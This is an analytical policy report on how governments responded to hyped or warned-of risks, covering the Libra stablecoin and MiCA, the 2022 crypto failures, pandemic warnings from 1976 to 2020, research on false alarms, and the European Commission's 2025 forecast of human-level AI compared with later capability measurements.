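Protective financial rules began with Libra, a digital currency for payments anywhere in the world that Facebook and more than two dozen partners announced on 18 June 2019. Libra would be a stablecoin, a token designed to hold a steady value, backed by a reserve of bank deposits and short-term government bonds in several currencies. Facebook presented it as a service for the 1.7 billion adults without a bank account.

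Finance ministries had mostly tolerated Bitcoin, which few people used to buy things, but Facebook, which was planning Libra, had about 2.4 billion monthly users. If a tenth of them had put $100 each into Libra, its reserve would have held $24 billion. If a scare had then led holders to ask for their money back at once, the reserve would have had to sell bonds quickly into a falling market. People in countries with weak currencies might have abandoned them for Libra altogether. In September 2019 the French finance minister, Bruno Le Maire, said that Europe could not authorise Libra on its soil. That December the EU's member governments and the European Commission jointly declared that no global stablecoin should operate in the EU until its risks had been addressed.

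This resembles criti-hype, since ministers took Facebook's ambitions at face value and treated them as a threat. Given what ministers could know in 2019, though, they were right to take those ambitions seriously. Libra may have been unlikely to succeed, but Facebook could have signed up millions of people within weeks, far faster than any parliament can pass a law.

The Commission proposed its Markets in Crypto-Assets regulation (MiCA) in September 2020. The EU's banking and securities authorities had already advised in January 2019 that crypto-assets needed attention at the European level, but Libra made the matter urgent and shaped the chapters on stablecoins. Libra's backers meanwhile scaled the plan down to coins tied to single currencies, renamed it Diem, and sold what was left in January 2022 without ever launching it. MiCA became law in 2023.

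The law outlived Libra partly because its drafters wrote it to cover stablecoins and crypto-asset companies in general. Issuers of any stablecoin need authorisation and a reserve, and must buy coins back at face value. Any company that holds or exchanges crypto-assets for customers needs a licence, must keep their assets separate from its own, and is liable if it loses them through its own fault. One provision does reflect the concerns about Libra in 2019. If people use a stablecoin tied to a foreign currency for more than a million payments and €200 million a day within a single currency area, the issuer must stop issuing it.

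### The failures of 2022

MiCA came too late to protect customers from the crypto failures of 2022. In May, TerraUSD, a stablecoin with about $18 billion in circulation, collapsed because it relied on a sister token for its value and had far too few reserves. Celsius, a company that took crypto deposits and lent them out, froze withdrawals in June and went bankrupt in July. In November the exchange FTX went bankrupt with about $8 billion of customers' money missing. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had allowed his trading firm to use the money, and a US judge later sentenced him to 25 years in prison.

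Australia's roadmap had praised the country's rules for cryptocurrency exchanges, which were among the first in the world. Since April 2018, exchanges had been required to register and report suspicious transactions. These rules targeted money laundering, so an exchange could comply fully and still lose all the assets its customers held there. About 30,000 people in Australia had accounts with FTX when it collapsed. The government did not introduce a bill to license such platforms until November 2025.

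Japan had better rules, and its FTX customers recovered their assets sooner than most others. After the Tokyo exchange Mt. Gox lost its customers' bitcoin in 2014, Japan required exchanges to register and later to hold customers' money in trust and nearly all their crypto-assets offline. FTX's Japanese customers could withdraw their assets from February 2023, about three months after the bankruptcy. Most other customers waited until 2025 and then received the November 2022 dollar value of their holdings plus interest, although bitcoin was by then worth several times as much. Japan adopted its rules in response to an actual loss rather than hype, and they addressed custody, where the harm had occurred.

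Walport noted this weakness in 2016, when he wrote that thieves had stolen bitcoin from the "wallets" that hold it but the ledger had stayed secure. But he also wrote that his report was "not about Bitcoin". Consumers lost money in the part of the technology he had set aside, while officials concentrated on land registries and passports.

### European and American rules in 2026

MiCA's stablecoin rules have applied since June 2024 and the rest since December 2024. Companies that were already operating could continue under national law until 1 July 2026, but every crypto exchange serving the EU now needs a licence.

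MiCA still has gaps. It does not cover crypto lending, so it would not have stopped the lending business that ruined Celsius's customers. A company licensed in one member state can operate in all of them, so the system is only as strict as its most lenient regulator. In 2025 the EU's securities authority criticised how Malta had approved one firm, and that December the Commission proposed that the authority supervise crypto companies directly. Critics also object to the requirement that issuers keep at least 30% of a stablecoin's reserve in banks. They have a point, because in March 2023 the stablecoin USDC briefly fell well below a dollar when $3.3 billion of its reserve was stuck in the failed Silicon Valley Bank.

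The United States moved later. The GENIUS Act, signed in July 2025, requires stablecoin issuers to hold a dollar of safe assets for each dollar of coins and to publish their holdings every month. It takes effect no later than 18 January 2027. The House of Representatives also passed a separate bill on exchanges in July 2025, the CLARITY Act, which would divide their supervision between two federal regulators. Congress therefore completed a law on stablecoins, the kind of product Facebook had proposed, before it completed one on exchanges, the kind of company that had lost customers' money.

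### Adoption and protection compared

The Australian government's known spending on blockchain was small, at about A$6.2 million for the agency's study, the two pilot grants and A$350,000 of work on international standards. The big loss fell on ASX, a private company, and on the firms that depended on it. Small public pilots can be a reasonable way to learn, even if most fail, as long as somebody publishes the results. The agency did this with its A$200,000 study, but the people running the 43 aid projects did not.

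Financial rules outlasted the public pilots, but that alone does not show that the rules were worthwhile or that spending on adoption was wasted. Bad laws also last, because repealing them takes effort, and MiCA imposes costs on honest companies every year. No large exchange licensed under the law has yet failed in a way that tested whether customers get their assets back. The case for MiCA therefore rests on expected losses. Exchanges had been failing since at least 2014, customers could lose billions at a time, and it costs little by comparison to keep customers' assets separate from the company's. By that standard, the EU, the United States and Australia were all under-prepared in 2022. The EU has since put much of the right protection in place, probably some years earlier than it would have without the alarm about Libra.

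### Whether testing the technology improved officials' judgement

Preparedness includes the ability to judge claims, and officials who had tried blockchain themselves might be harder to fool the next time. Alexander's team is the best example. They had built prototypes with other agencies, insisted on talking to vendors' engineers instead of their sales staff, and reached a sensible conclusion within months.

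This shows that officials who examined blockchain judged it well, but not that the experience helped them judge other technologies. They may have been sceptical to begin with because they bought software for a living. Researchers would need to follow officials who had run pilots and similar officials who had not, and compare how each group assessed the next technology. The blockchain pilots don't provide that comparison, so the idea that the experience helped is plausible but unproven.

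The roadmap also shows that one government office's good judgement may not reach another. Its passage on the Digital Transformation Agency's work includes the advice to start from the problem but leaves out Alexander's view that every use of blockchain had a better alternative. By the time the roadmap came out, the agency had moved the unspent A$500,000 to other work.

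## Pandemic warnings from 1976 to 2020, and what a false alarm does to the next warning

Officials could ask to see blockchain working before they adopted it, but a pandemic warning concerns an event that has not happened, and health officials may have only weeks to decide how to respond. Flu is a natural hazard rather than a promoted technology, though companies do sell vaccines and drugs against it. Even so, people who warn of pandemics have been accused, like technology promoters, of exaggerating something that came to little. This case also has the best evidence on lost credibility, because researchers have studied how people respond after mistaken warnings about tornadoes, icy roads and floods.

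### The American vaccination campaign of 1976

In February 1976 a soldier at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, died of a flu virus that normally infects pigs, and tests showed it had spread among other recruits. Scientists thought a related virus had caused the 1918 pandemic, which killed tens of millions of people, and few people under 50 had any immunity to the Fort Dix virus. In March President Gerald Ford announced a campaign to vaccinate the whole country. Officials aimed to finish before December, and Congress provided $135 million, according to the foreword to the official study, available from the National Academies Press.

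No case appeared outside the Fort Dix cluster. As Klein recounts for History.com, dozens of vaccinated people then developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disorder that can cause paralysis. The government stopped the campaign on 16 December, after 45 million people had received the vaccine. Later research estimated roughly one extra case per 100,000 vaccinations, which would be about 450 extra cases.

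Preparing for swine flu was reasonable in March 1976. A repeat of 1918 could have killed several hundred thousand Americans. If a vaccine could have prevented 100,000 of those deaths, a $135 million vaccination program would have saved 1,000 lives on average even if the chance of such a pandemic was only 1%. Vaccinating everyone immediately is harder to defend. Immunizing all of the roughly 215 million Americans would have caused about 2,000 cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome whether or not a pandemic came. Nobody knew that figure in advance, but officials could have made the vaccine and stored it until a second outbreak appeared. They feared that flu would spread faster than clinics could give injections, which is a serious objection to waiting. Vaccinating the people at highest risk and storing the remaining doses would have partly addressed it.

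In *The Swine Flu Affair*, the National Academy of Sciences' official study, the political scientist Richard Neustadt and the doctor Harvey Fineberg criticised officials for deciding everything at once and for not settling in advance what evidence would make them reconsider. Within two weeks of becoming health secretary in 1977, Joseph Califano, who commissioned the study, had to decide whether to release vaccine that the government was withholding. The vaccine also protected high-risk people against A/Victoria, another strain of flu that did spread. The campaign against swine flu, which never spread, had therefore interrupted protection against A/Victoria.

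### The mild pandemic of 2009

In spring 2009 another swine flu virus spread from North America, this time around the world, and in June the World Health Organization (WHO) declared a pandemic. Hallett (2024) counts 457 deaths in the United Kingdom in *Module 1*, the first report of Britain's public inquiry into Covid-19. The official worldwide count was 18,449 deaths, but a later estimate that includes untested people is about 284,000. Seasonal flu kills at least that many people in a typical year.

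By 2010 many European politicians thought the WHO had exaggerated the danger of swine flu. That June the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe adopted a report in which the British MP Paul Flynn accused the WHO and national health authorities of wasting public money and spreading unjustified fear. The same month, the *British Medical Journal* and the Bureau of Investigative Journalism reported that experts who had helped write the WHO's 2004 guidance on flu drugs had taken money from the drugs' manufacturers. The WHO had also kept the names of its emergency advisers secret. Critics also noted that, shortly before declaring the pandemic, it had removed from its website a description of pandemics as causing enormous numbers of deaths.

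Fineberg, who co-wrote the 1976 study, led an independent review that reported in 2011. The reviewers found no evidence that commercial interests had swayed the WHO's decisions, but they criticised its secrecy and its lack of a clear measure of severity. The WHO's pandemic phases described how widely a virus had spread, not how many people it would kill. The declaration was therefore correct, but many people took the word "pandemic" to mean something like 1918. Publishing a range for the likely number of deaths, and lowering it as evidence came in, would probably have prevented much of the anger.

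Governments had also been stockpiling antiviral drugs since the bird flu scare of the mid-2000s. Britain's National Audit Office reported in 2013 that the health department had spent £424 million on Tamiflu. The department had written off £74 million of this stock because NHS organisations had kept poor records of how they stored it during the pandemic. In 2014 Cochrane, a network that reviews medical evidence, concluded that Tamiflu shortened adults' symptoms from 7 days to 6.3, and that the trials gave no good evidence that it reduced hospital admissions. Other researchers, who had studied patients already in hospital, thought the drug saved lives.

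Flu pandemics had struck in 1918, 1957 and 1968, or about three times in a century. If the chance was 3% a year and the Tamiflu stock lasted ten years, the chance of at least one pandemic in that time was about 26%. To be worth £424 million, the stock would have had to prevent a loss of about £1.6 billion when a pandemic came, or 1,600 deaths valued at £1 million each. In a pandemic that killed hundreds of thousands of people in Britain, a drug that cut deaths by 1% would have been enough. The purchase was therefore easy to justify if Tamiflu saved lives at all, and otherwise a waste. The government had a good idea of the chance of a pandemic, but it was badly placed to judge the drug because ministers had bought it without seeing all the trial data, which the manufacturer, Roche, took years to release.

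### What France let go and what Britain kept

France ordered 94 million doses of the 2009 vaccine but vaccinated fewer than one in ten of its people, and opponents ridiculed the health minister, Roselyne Bachelot, for overspending. At the end of 2009 the state also held well over a billion protective masks. By early 2020 it had fewer than 150 million. The embarrassment of 2009 probably made it harder for later ministers to ask for hundreds of millions of new masks, but the stock also shrank because officials had decided that employers should keep their own.

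Britain continued to expect a flu pandemic after the mild outbreak of 2009, but officials changed their idea of how bad it would be. Flu topped the national risk register from 2008 to 2020, according to *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026). The BBC's *How the UK planned for the wrong pandemic* quotes Hallett's view that the 2009 outbreak "lulled" the country into a false sense of security. The 2011 strategy aimed to limit the damage from a virus that planners assumed would spread anyway, and they gave little thought to suppressing it. Officials still believed the warning but drew too much from the latest example. This was not strictly a false-alarm effect, because the pandemic had arrived as predicted.

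In July 2024 Baroness Hallett, the former judge who chairs the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, said in her statement on its first findings, the *Module 1 Report*, that "the UK prepared for the wrong pandemic". In 2019 many people in Britain and abroad had believed that the country was among the best prepared in the world. Yet it had no system for testing, contact tracing and isolation that it could expand quickly. The government had never properly tested its 2011 pandemic strategy, and when Covid-19 came it neither applied nor adapted the strategy, and eventually abandoned it. More than 200,000 people in Britain died of Covid-19.

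A summary by NHS Providers (2024), which represents health service organisations, lists five flaws that the inquiry found in the way officials assessed risk. These include relying too much on a single scenario, pandemic flu, and planning for the effects of a disease instead of preventing its spread. Officials did consider other new infections, but assumed that one would kill at most a few hundred people in the worst case. They had reasons to expect worse, since the coronavirus that causes SARS had killed about 800 people in 2003, and in 2016 British officials rehearsed an outbreak of MERS, another coronavirus disease, in Exercise Alice. Mengesha and colleagues add that the flu plans did not account for spread by people without symptoms, which made Covid-19 much harder to contain.

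Some scientists disagreed that Britain's mistake was preparing for the "wrong pandemic". Thomas House, a mathematical statistician at the University of Manchester, told the Science Media Centre it made little sense to him to say that Britain had prepared for flu and not Covid. Another expert told the centre that the plans ignored the possibility of holding back a wave of infection until vaccines were ready, which made them as unfit for flu as for other viruses.

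This criticism is largely right. The flu antivirals were useless against Covid-19, although flu had been a sensible danger to prepare for. Masks and gloves bought for flu were useful against both. The ability to test and trace would have helped against many viruses, including a severe flu, so its absence was clearly under-preparation. Capability-based planning is meant to expose such gaps, and Hallett recommended something close to it. She wanted officials to assess a wider range of risks, hold a national pandemic exercise at least every three years, and publish the results.

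### Do false alarms make people ignore warnings?

About three-quarters of American tornado warnings are false alarms, so researchers can test whether false alarms lead people to ignore later warnings. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared more than 20,000 tornadoes between 1986 and 2004. After allowing for each tornado's strength, the length of advance warning and other factors, it found that tornadoes killed and injured more people where more of the earlier warnings had been false. A rise of one standard deviation in the false-alarm rate, a typical difference between places, was associated with 12–29% more deaths and 14–32% more injuries.

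The study measured casualties but not whether people had ignored a warning, and places with many false alarms may differ in ways the data did not capture. Surveys that asked people directly give mixed results. In telephone interviews with 804 people, Trainor and colleagues found in 2015 that those in counties with more false alarms were less likely to protect themselves, even though they did not know their county's rate was high. This is hard to explain if people stop responding because they have learned to distrust the warnings.

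Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect*, surveyed 4,162 people in twelve south-eastern states and found no such effect for tornado warnings. On average, respondents guessed that 39% of warnings in their area were false, but the actual average for their counties was about 87%. The actual rate predicted neither their guesses nor whether they had taken shelter or collected supplies. People who thought false alarms were more common were slightly more likely to have taken these precautions, perhaps because those who pay attention to warnings also notice the mistaken ones. When asked what they would do after a false alarm, 58% said they would be more likely to listen and follow directions next time, and 38% said they would be more likely to second-guess the warning. People's predictions of their own behaviour are weak evidence, but most respondents did not feel cheated by false alarms,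 and their most common reactions were relief and gratitude.

A laboratory experiment can separate the effect of false alarms from differences between places. *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015) describes an experiment in which 354 students decided whether to salt a town's roads each night. LeClerc's doctoral thesis, *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (2014), gives the details. Salting cost $1,000 of the game's money, and leaving the roads untreated on a freezing night cost $5,000, so salting was worthwhile whenever the chance of freezing was at least 20%. A computer advised each student when to salt, and some groups received more cautious advice than others over the same 60 nights, 18 of which were freezing. The table shows the results, with the number of missed nights calculated from LeClerc's figures. A compliance score of 1.00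 means that the advice made no difference to what people did.

| Chance of freezing at which the computer advised salting | Times it advised salting | False alarms | Freezing nights missed | Trust, from 1 to 6 | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56 | 38 | 0 | 2.33 | 1.05 |
| 20% | 45 | 29 | 2 | 2.63 | 1.16 |
| 30% | 30 | 18 | 6 | 2.74 | 1.17 |
| 40% | 15 | 8 | 11 | 2.76 | 1.00 |

False alarms reduced some of the influence of the most cautious advice. But raising the threshold from 20% to 30%, which removed 11 false alarms, made no significant difference to trust, compliance or the quality of decisions. At 40% the computer missed most of the freezing nights, and compliance disappeared. Telling people the chance of freezing along with the advice worked better than raising the threshold. At the 20% threshold, this raised compliance from 1.11 to 1.20 and brought decisions closer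 to the best possible ones.

The students risked a few dollars at most, and the false-alarm rate varied only between 53% and 68%, so the experiment cannot show what happens after a long run of alarms that are nearly all false. The advantage of giving probabilities also may not hold for rare disasters, because people can take a low probability as a reason to do nothing. In an earlier version of the game, students who saw a probability of about 17–23% salted less often than those who saw only a temperature forecast, although salting was the right choice.

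### Rare disasters and slow recovery of trust

Pandemics come decades apart, so people have few chances to see a warning proved right. *Impact of cry wolf effects on social preparedness* (Sawada, Kanai and Kotani, 2022) explores this problem with a computer model of a town that receives flood warnings. The town's preparedness is the average of its memory of past floods and its trust in the warnings, each on a scale from 0 to 1. Memory rises after a damaging flood and then halves every 25 years. In the basic version, trust rises by 0.1 after a correct warning and falls by 0.1 after a false alarm or a missed flood. When a warning comes before a real flood, the damage is multiplied by 0.2 raised to the power of the town's preparedness.

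Suppose memory is 0.4 and trust is 0.8. Preparedness is then 0.6, and a flood does 38% of the damage it would have done without a warning. Five false alarms in a row cut trust to 0.3. If memory stays the same, preparedness falls to 0.35, and even with a correct warning the same flood does 57% of the unwarned damage, 1.5 times as much as before.

Sawada and colleagues ran simulations of 1,000 years each and repeated most of their experiments 250 times with different starting conditions and warning thresholds. In one example, a run of false alarms in years 430 to 440 made a flood in year 452 more damaging, even though the town had received an accurate warning. The warning threshold mattered most in towns with high levees, where floods are rare, so people forget them and forecasters have few chances to regain trust.

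Sawada and colleagues' model assumes that false alarms reduce trust, so it cannot show that they do. They also had no data for setting the relative weight of memory and trust. Evidence from real floods is thin. *Does the Performance of a Flood Early Warning System Affect Casualties* (Kotani, Ogawa and Matsushima, 2025) covers 127 Japanese municipalities hit by the floods of 2018. Deaths, injuries and property losses were higher where more warnings had been false. But Kotani and colleagues had false-alarm rates for only four prefectures, measured during the same floods, and had to assume that every municipality in a prefecture shared one rate, so they were in effect comparing four places.

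No study measures how governments respond to a false alarm about a pandemic, and the limited historical evidence is mixed. The United States ran an even larger vaccination campaign in 2009 despite the failure of 1976, whereas France let its mask stockpile run down within about a decade. False alarms probably weaken the next warning, but by much less than people tend to assume, and they may reduce preparedness budgets more than they reduce belief in warnings.

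### What a listener should conclude

How much trust people lose after a false alarm may differ from how much they should lose. Suppose 20 of 1,000 situations that look alike in advance turn out to be dangerous, so the chance of danger before any warning is 2%. One source warns in 90% of the dangerous situations and 30% of the harmless ones, which gives 18 correct warnings and 294 false ones. After one of its warnings, the chance of danger is 18 out of 312, or about 6%. That is above the 4% threshold at which the modest protective programme described at the start of this report pays for itself, so the source is useful even though 94% of its warnings are false alarms.

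A second source warns in 90% of dangerous situations and 90% of harmless ones. It gives 18 correct warnings and 882 false ones, so the chance of danger after a warning is 18 out of 900, still 2%. Its warnings add no information, so a listener who discovers this should return to the original estimate, not to zero. A warning should lower the estimate only if it is more common when there is no danger. A source that warned in 30% of dangerous situations and 90% of harmless ones would bring the chance down to 0.7%, but few sources are so consistently wrong.

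In practice the listener may not know whether a source is the useful one or the uninformative one. If they think the two equally likely, a warning raises their estimate of the chance of danger from 2% to 3%. If the warning proves false, the chance that the source is uninformative rises from 50% to 75%, because the uninformative source gives three times as many false alarms. The next warning then raises the estimate of danger only to 2.4%, and after a second false alarm, a third warning raises it only to 2.1%. It is therefore reasonable to lose trust in a source quickly, though the estimate of danger never drops below 2%.

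The listener should also count the times when the source correctly gave no warning, which are easy to forget because nothing happened. The useful source is silent in 70% of harmless situations and the uninformative one in only 10%, so each correct silence favours the useful source by 7 to 1. One correct silence therefore almost cancels two false alarms, which together count against the useful source by 9 to 1. Critics who list only an organisation's mistaken warnings leave out much of the evidence about whether it is worth listening to.

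All this depends on the 2% estimate coming from somewhere other than the source of the warnings. For flu it does, because the pandemics of 1918, 1957 and 1968 are on record regardless of the WHO's credibility. If the estimate came from the people who gave the false alarms, discrediting them weakens it too, and the listener has to find another basis for it. Finding one is harder for a danger with no historical record. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) describes a similar problem with the thresholds that AI companies set for their own safety measures, where false positives damage credibility and create pressure to relax standards. Some relaxation may be justified after a false alarm, but any protection that was worth having before the warning is still worth having.

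## The European Commission's 2025 forecast of human-level AI, and how AI forecasts have fared

Governments preparing for advanced AI have no past cases to count, as flu planners did, so they must rely on forecasts. On 20 May 2025 Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, the EU's executive, gave one in *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Annual EU Budget Conference* (2025). She said that when officials negotiated the current budget, they thought AI would approach human reasoning only around 2050. "Now we expect this to happen already next year," she added. In November a group of scientists asked her to withdraw the statement, which they regarded as company hype.

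### One example in a budget speech

Von der Leyen was arguing that the EU's seven-year budget should be more flexible. Officials had committed 90% of the money at the start, using plans they made in 2019 and 2020, and less than 4% was flexible. She cited AI, floods and heatwaves as examples of developments that can surprise planners. She then said that nobody could determine where innovation would lead by the end of the next budget. That is a good argument for flexibility regardless of when, or whether, human-level AI arrives.

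Her wording had also become firmer. In *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Artificial Intelligence Action Summit*, given in Paris that February, von der Leyen (2025) had said, "Some expect models that will approach human reasoning within a year's time." Fourteen weeks later, she said "we expect". Brown saw scientific claims lose their caveats between the laboratory and the press release, and von der Leyen's forecast similarly lost one between two speeches.

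The phrase "approach human reasoning" is vague enough that people interpreted it differently. In *European Commission asked by 73 scientists to withdraw 'AI hype' statement* (2025), the news service MLex summarised it as a claim that AI would reach human-level reasoning. A post on LessWrong, a forum where many people worry about AI risk, was titled *President of European Commission expects human level AI*, though its author thought "approaching" was reasonable and took the remark as a general shift towards earlier dates.

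In RTÉ's *Scientists call on EU Commission President to withdraw AI comment*, a Commission spokesperson said the Commission was not predicting human-level AI in 2026, only saying that progress was faster than older forecasts had suggested. This claim is weaker than von der Leyen's but easier to defend. In a 2022 survey of AI researchers, the middle estimate for when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people was about 2060. A larger survey a year later put it at 2047, more than a decade earlier but still well after 2026.

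### Three company chiefs and a professor

The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a campaign group, filed an access-to-documents request asking the Commission where the forecast came from. According to L'Indipendente's *La Commissione Europea si allinea ufficialmente alla voce delle Big Tech* (2025), the Commission took about three months to reply. It cited the professional knowledge of its own departments and a review of scientific literature, and named four people. Three run companies that profit from AI: Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. The fourth is Yoshua Bengio, a professor at the University of Montreal who won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize.

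The scientists' open letter of 10 November named only the three chiefs. It dismissed their claims as "marketing statements driven by profit-motive and ideology" (text reproduced on a Czech blog, *AI a velká očekávání (4)*, 2025). The letter had 73 signatories that day and more than 200 a week later. The signatories wanted von der Leyen to retract the statement and seek impartial evidence, and said such claims weakened Commission staff's ability to assess AI companies just as the Commission was starting to regulate them.

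The letter was right that the Commission relied mostly on company chiefs, but it should have mentioned Bengio, who was harder to dismiss as a salesman than the other three. His estimate didn't support the Commission's date, though, because in 2023 he had thought superhuman AI was probably 5 to 20 years away. Huang's best-known estimate, from March 2024, was that AI might pass any human test within five years. Altman wrote in January 2025 that OpenAI knew how to build AGI, which it defines as systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, but he didn't say when it would. Only Amodei had published something close to "next year". He wrote in October 2024 that powerful AI could come as early as 2026 but could also take much longer.

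If a company chief would predict rapid progress whatever the evidence, the prediction tells listeners little. They should look for a better source rather than conclude that progress will be slow. Combs (2025), in *Ursula von der Leyen urged to retract AI comments on superintelligence*, reported the ICCL's view that the Commission was also feeding a speculative bubble. A bubble in share prices would be weak evidence of how good the models are, since investors can pay too much for a technology that works.

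The ICCL then complained to the European Ombudsman that the Commission's reply contained at least one link generated by ChatGPT, according to RTÉ's *ICCL files complaint against European Commission over use of ChatGPT*. The Commission answered that humans always oversee its use of AI. The lapse was small but awkward, because the reply was meant to show how carefully officials had checked a claim about AI.

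### Forecasts that came too early

Since the field of AI began, people have underestimated how long human-level AI would take. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In April 2024 Elon Musk said that AI smarter than the smartest human would probably arrive the following year, or within two years. Both dates have passed. Musk also said in 2019 that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the next year, but the company's first paid robotaxi service opened in June 2025, with about ten cars in one Texan city.

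Forecasts about jobs have made a different mistake by assuming that AI will replace workers once it can do one of their main tasks. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would read scans better within five years, or perhaps ten. Software did learn to read many kinds of scan well, but radiologists also talk to other doctors, decide which scans a patient needs and take responsibility for the result. By 2025 the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, employed about 55% more radiologists than in 2016. It is too early to judge Amodei's warning, made in May 2025, that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs within one to five years.

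Amodei's forecast about programming has a more mixed record. In March 2025 he expected AI to write 90% of code within three to six months and essentially all of it within a year. Six months later he said AI had reached 90% on some teams at Anthropic. The software industry as a whole had not reached that level, and many firms had barely changed how they worked.

Forecasts and surveys of AI adoption differ widely depending on who produces them. Gartner, the firm behind the hype cycle, forecast in 2023 that more than 80% of enterprises would have used generative AI by 2026. *Beyond the AI hype*, a guide for policymakers by the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, cites a McKinsey survey that seemed to show the world was on track, with 65% of respondents reporting regular use in 2024. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, found that only 13.5% of EU businesses with ten or more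 employees used any AI that year, and 20% in 2025. Consultants' surveys lean towards large firms interested in AI. A ministry that used the McKinsey figure to plan for AI's effects on small employers would have been years too early.

Even people who follow the measurements closely have sometimes expected too much. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, recalled that there had been reasonable arguments for very fast progress in 2025, which could have meant that by August AI would have a 50% success rate on programming tasks that take a person eight hours. The best public model at that time reached that rate only on tasks that take a little over two hours.

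### Forecasts that came too late

In mathematics, by contrast, forecasters mostly underestimated progress. In August 2021 the researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned professional forecasters to predict scores on MATH, a set of competition problems for school pupils on which the best model then scored about 7%. They expected 13% by June 2022 and 52% by June 2025. A Google model scored 50% in June 2022, nearly reaching the June 2025 forecast three years early.

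The International Mathematical Olympiad, the hardest mathematics contest for school pupils, is a clearer test of forecasts because a gold medal has a definite threshold. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters (people with an outstanding record of predicting world events) gave AI an average 2.3% chance of reaching gold by 2025, and AI experts gave it 8.6%. The same year Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, gave 8%, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, best known for warning that AI will kill everyone, gave at least 16%. In July 2025 systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems and scored 35 points out of 42, exactly the gold threshold.

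The result should shift some trust towards people who expected faster progress, at least on this kind of question, because it was 3.7 times as likely on the experts' estimate as on the superforecasters', and twice as likely on Yudkowsky's as on Christiano's. One surprise doesn't prove that the superforecasters were careless, since events with a 2.3% chance sometimes happen. The result is also much weaker evidence about whether Yudkowsky is right about extinction, which involves many claims that a mathematics contest can't test.

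Forecasters can also overcorrect. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) revisited her 14 January forecast of the longest software tasks that AI would be able to complete half the time by the end of the year. The best model in January could manage tasks of about five hours, and she had predicted 24 hours, with a range of 15 to 40. Seven weeks later a new model had scored about 12 hours, and she called her forecast much too conservative, although the uncertainty around that score ran from 5 to 66 hours. By November the best score was 27 hours. It came from a new and harder set of tasks, so the comparison is rough, but her January estimate now looks good.

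Across these examples, people have tended to underestimate how quickly AI would learn tasks with a checkable answer and to overestimate how quickly it would spread through the economy or replace whole occupations. The pattern is loose and drawn from well-known cases, which people remember partly because the forecasts missed. If it holds, harm from AI-assisted hacking could arrive early, because a hacker can check at once whether a break-in worked. Mass unemployment could come much later than the headlines suggest.

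### What two measurements found in November 2026

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures progress with the time horizon that Cotra was forecasting. Its staff collect tasks, mostly in software, and record how long skilled people take to finish them. A model's horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. A two-hour horizon does not mean that the model works for two hours, or that it can replace an employee for that long. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that performance drops substantially when people judge the whole result instead of running an automatic check.

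METR's first results came out two months before von der Leyen's speech. The best model had a horizon of about an hour, and horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019, or every four months more recently. An official could have projected the best model's horizon 20 months ahead, to November 2026, and got about 7 hours at the slower rate or 32 at the faster one. On 20 November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the best public models had horizons of up to 27 hours, with a doubling time of about 3.6 months. A forecast based on public data would have been much better than a date taken from company chiefs.

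Outside analysts have mostly supported the trend and doubted the exact numbers. The LessWrong writer ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in the human times, including people who had tried a task and failed. Doubling times moved by less than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, so a reported 12 hours could be anything from about 5 to 28. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, studied 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, even though both are tenfold jumps.

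Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested models on tasks that its own employees do, such as planning research projects and designing graphics. Its staff graded the results as they would grade a colleague's. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported in October that the two leading models scored 65% on average. By 17 November a newer model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, had reached 82%, while OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of ordinary benchmarks. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of the six models tested met the employee standard on any task. In research, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and stick with their first attempt.

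The two results are compatible. METR's headline number covers tasks where a computer can check the answer, and a model counts as having a 27-hour horizon even if it fails half the tasks of that length. Epoch asked whether a model's work was good enough to use, which depends on judgement as much as skill. METR found the same weakness when it tested judgement directly by asking models to design new tests of AI. Its researchers considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

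Taken literally, von der Leyen's sentence holds up fairly well. By the end of 2026 AI had approached human reasoning, and it had passed most people on many problems with checkable answers. It had not matched a competent professional across ordinary open-ended work. The scientists had a strong case that her evidence was poor, but a weaker one that her expectation was baseless.

### Promotion came first

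The expectation is clearest in the EU's plans to speed up AI. In its AI Continent plan, published in April 2025, a month before the speech, the Commission expected the next generation of models to bring a leap "towards Artificial General Intelligence", as Shrishak and Birhane (2025) pointed out in *AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course*. Kris Shrishak works for the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, and Abeba Birhane runs an AI accountability laboratory in Dublin. They also criticised a plan to triple the EU's data centre capacity in five to seven years, and a strategy that encourages organisations to consider AI in every policy decision.

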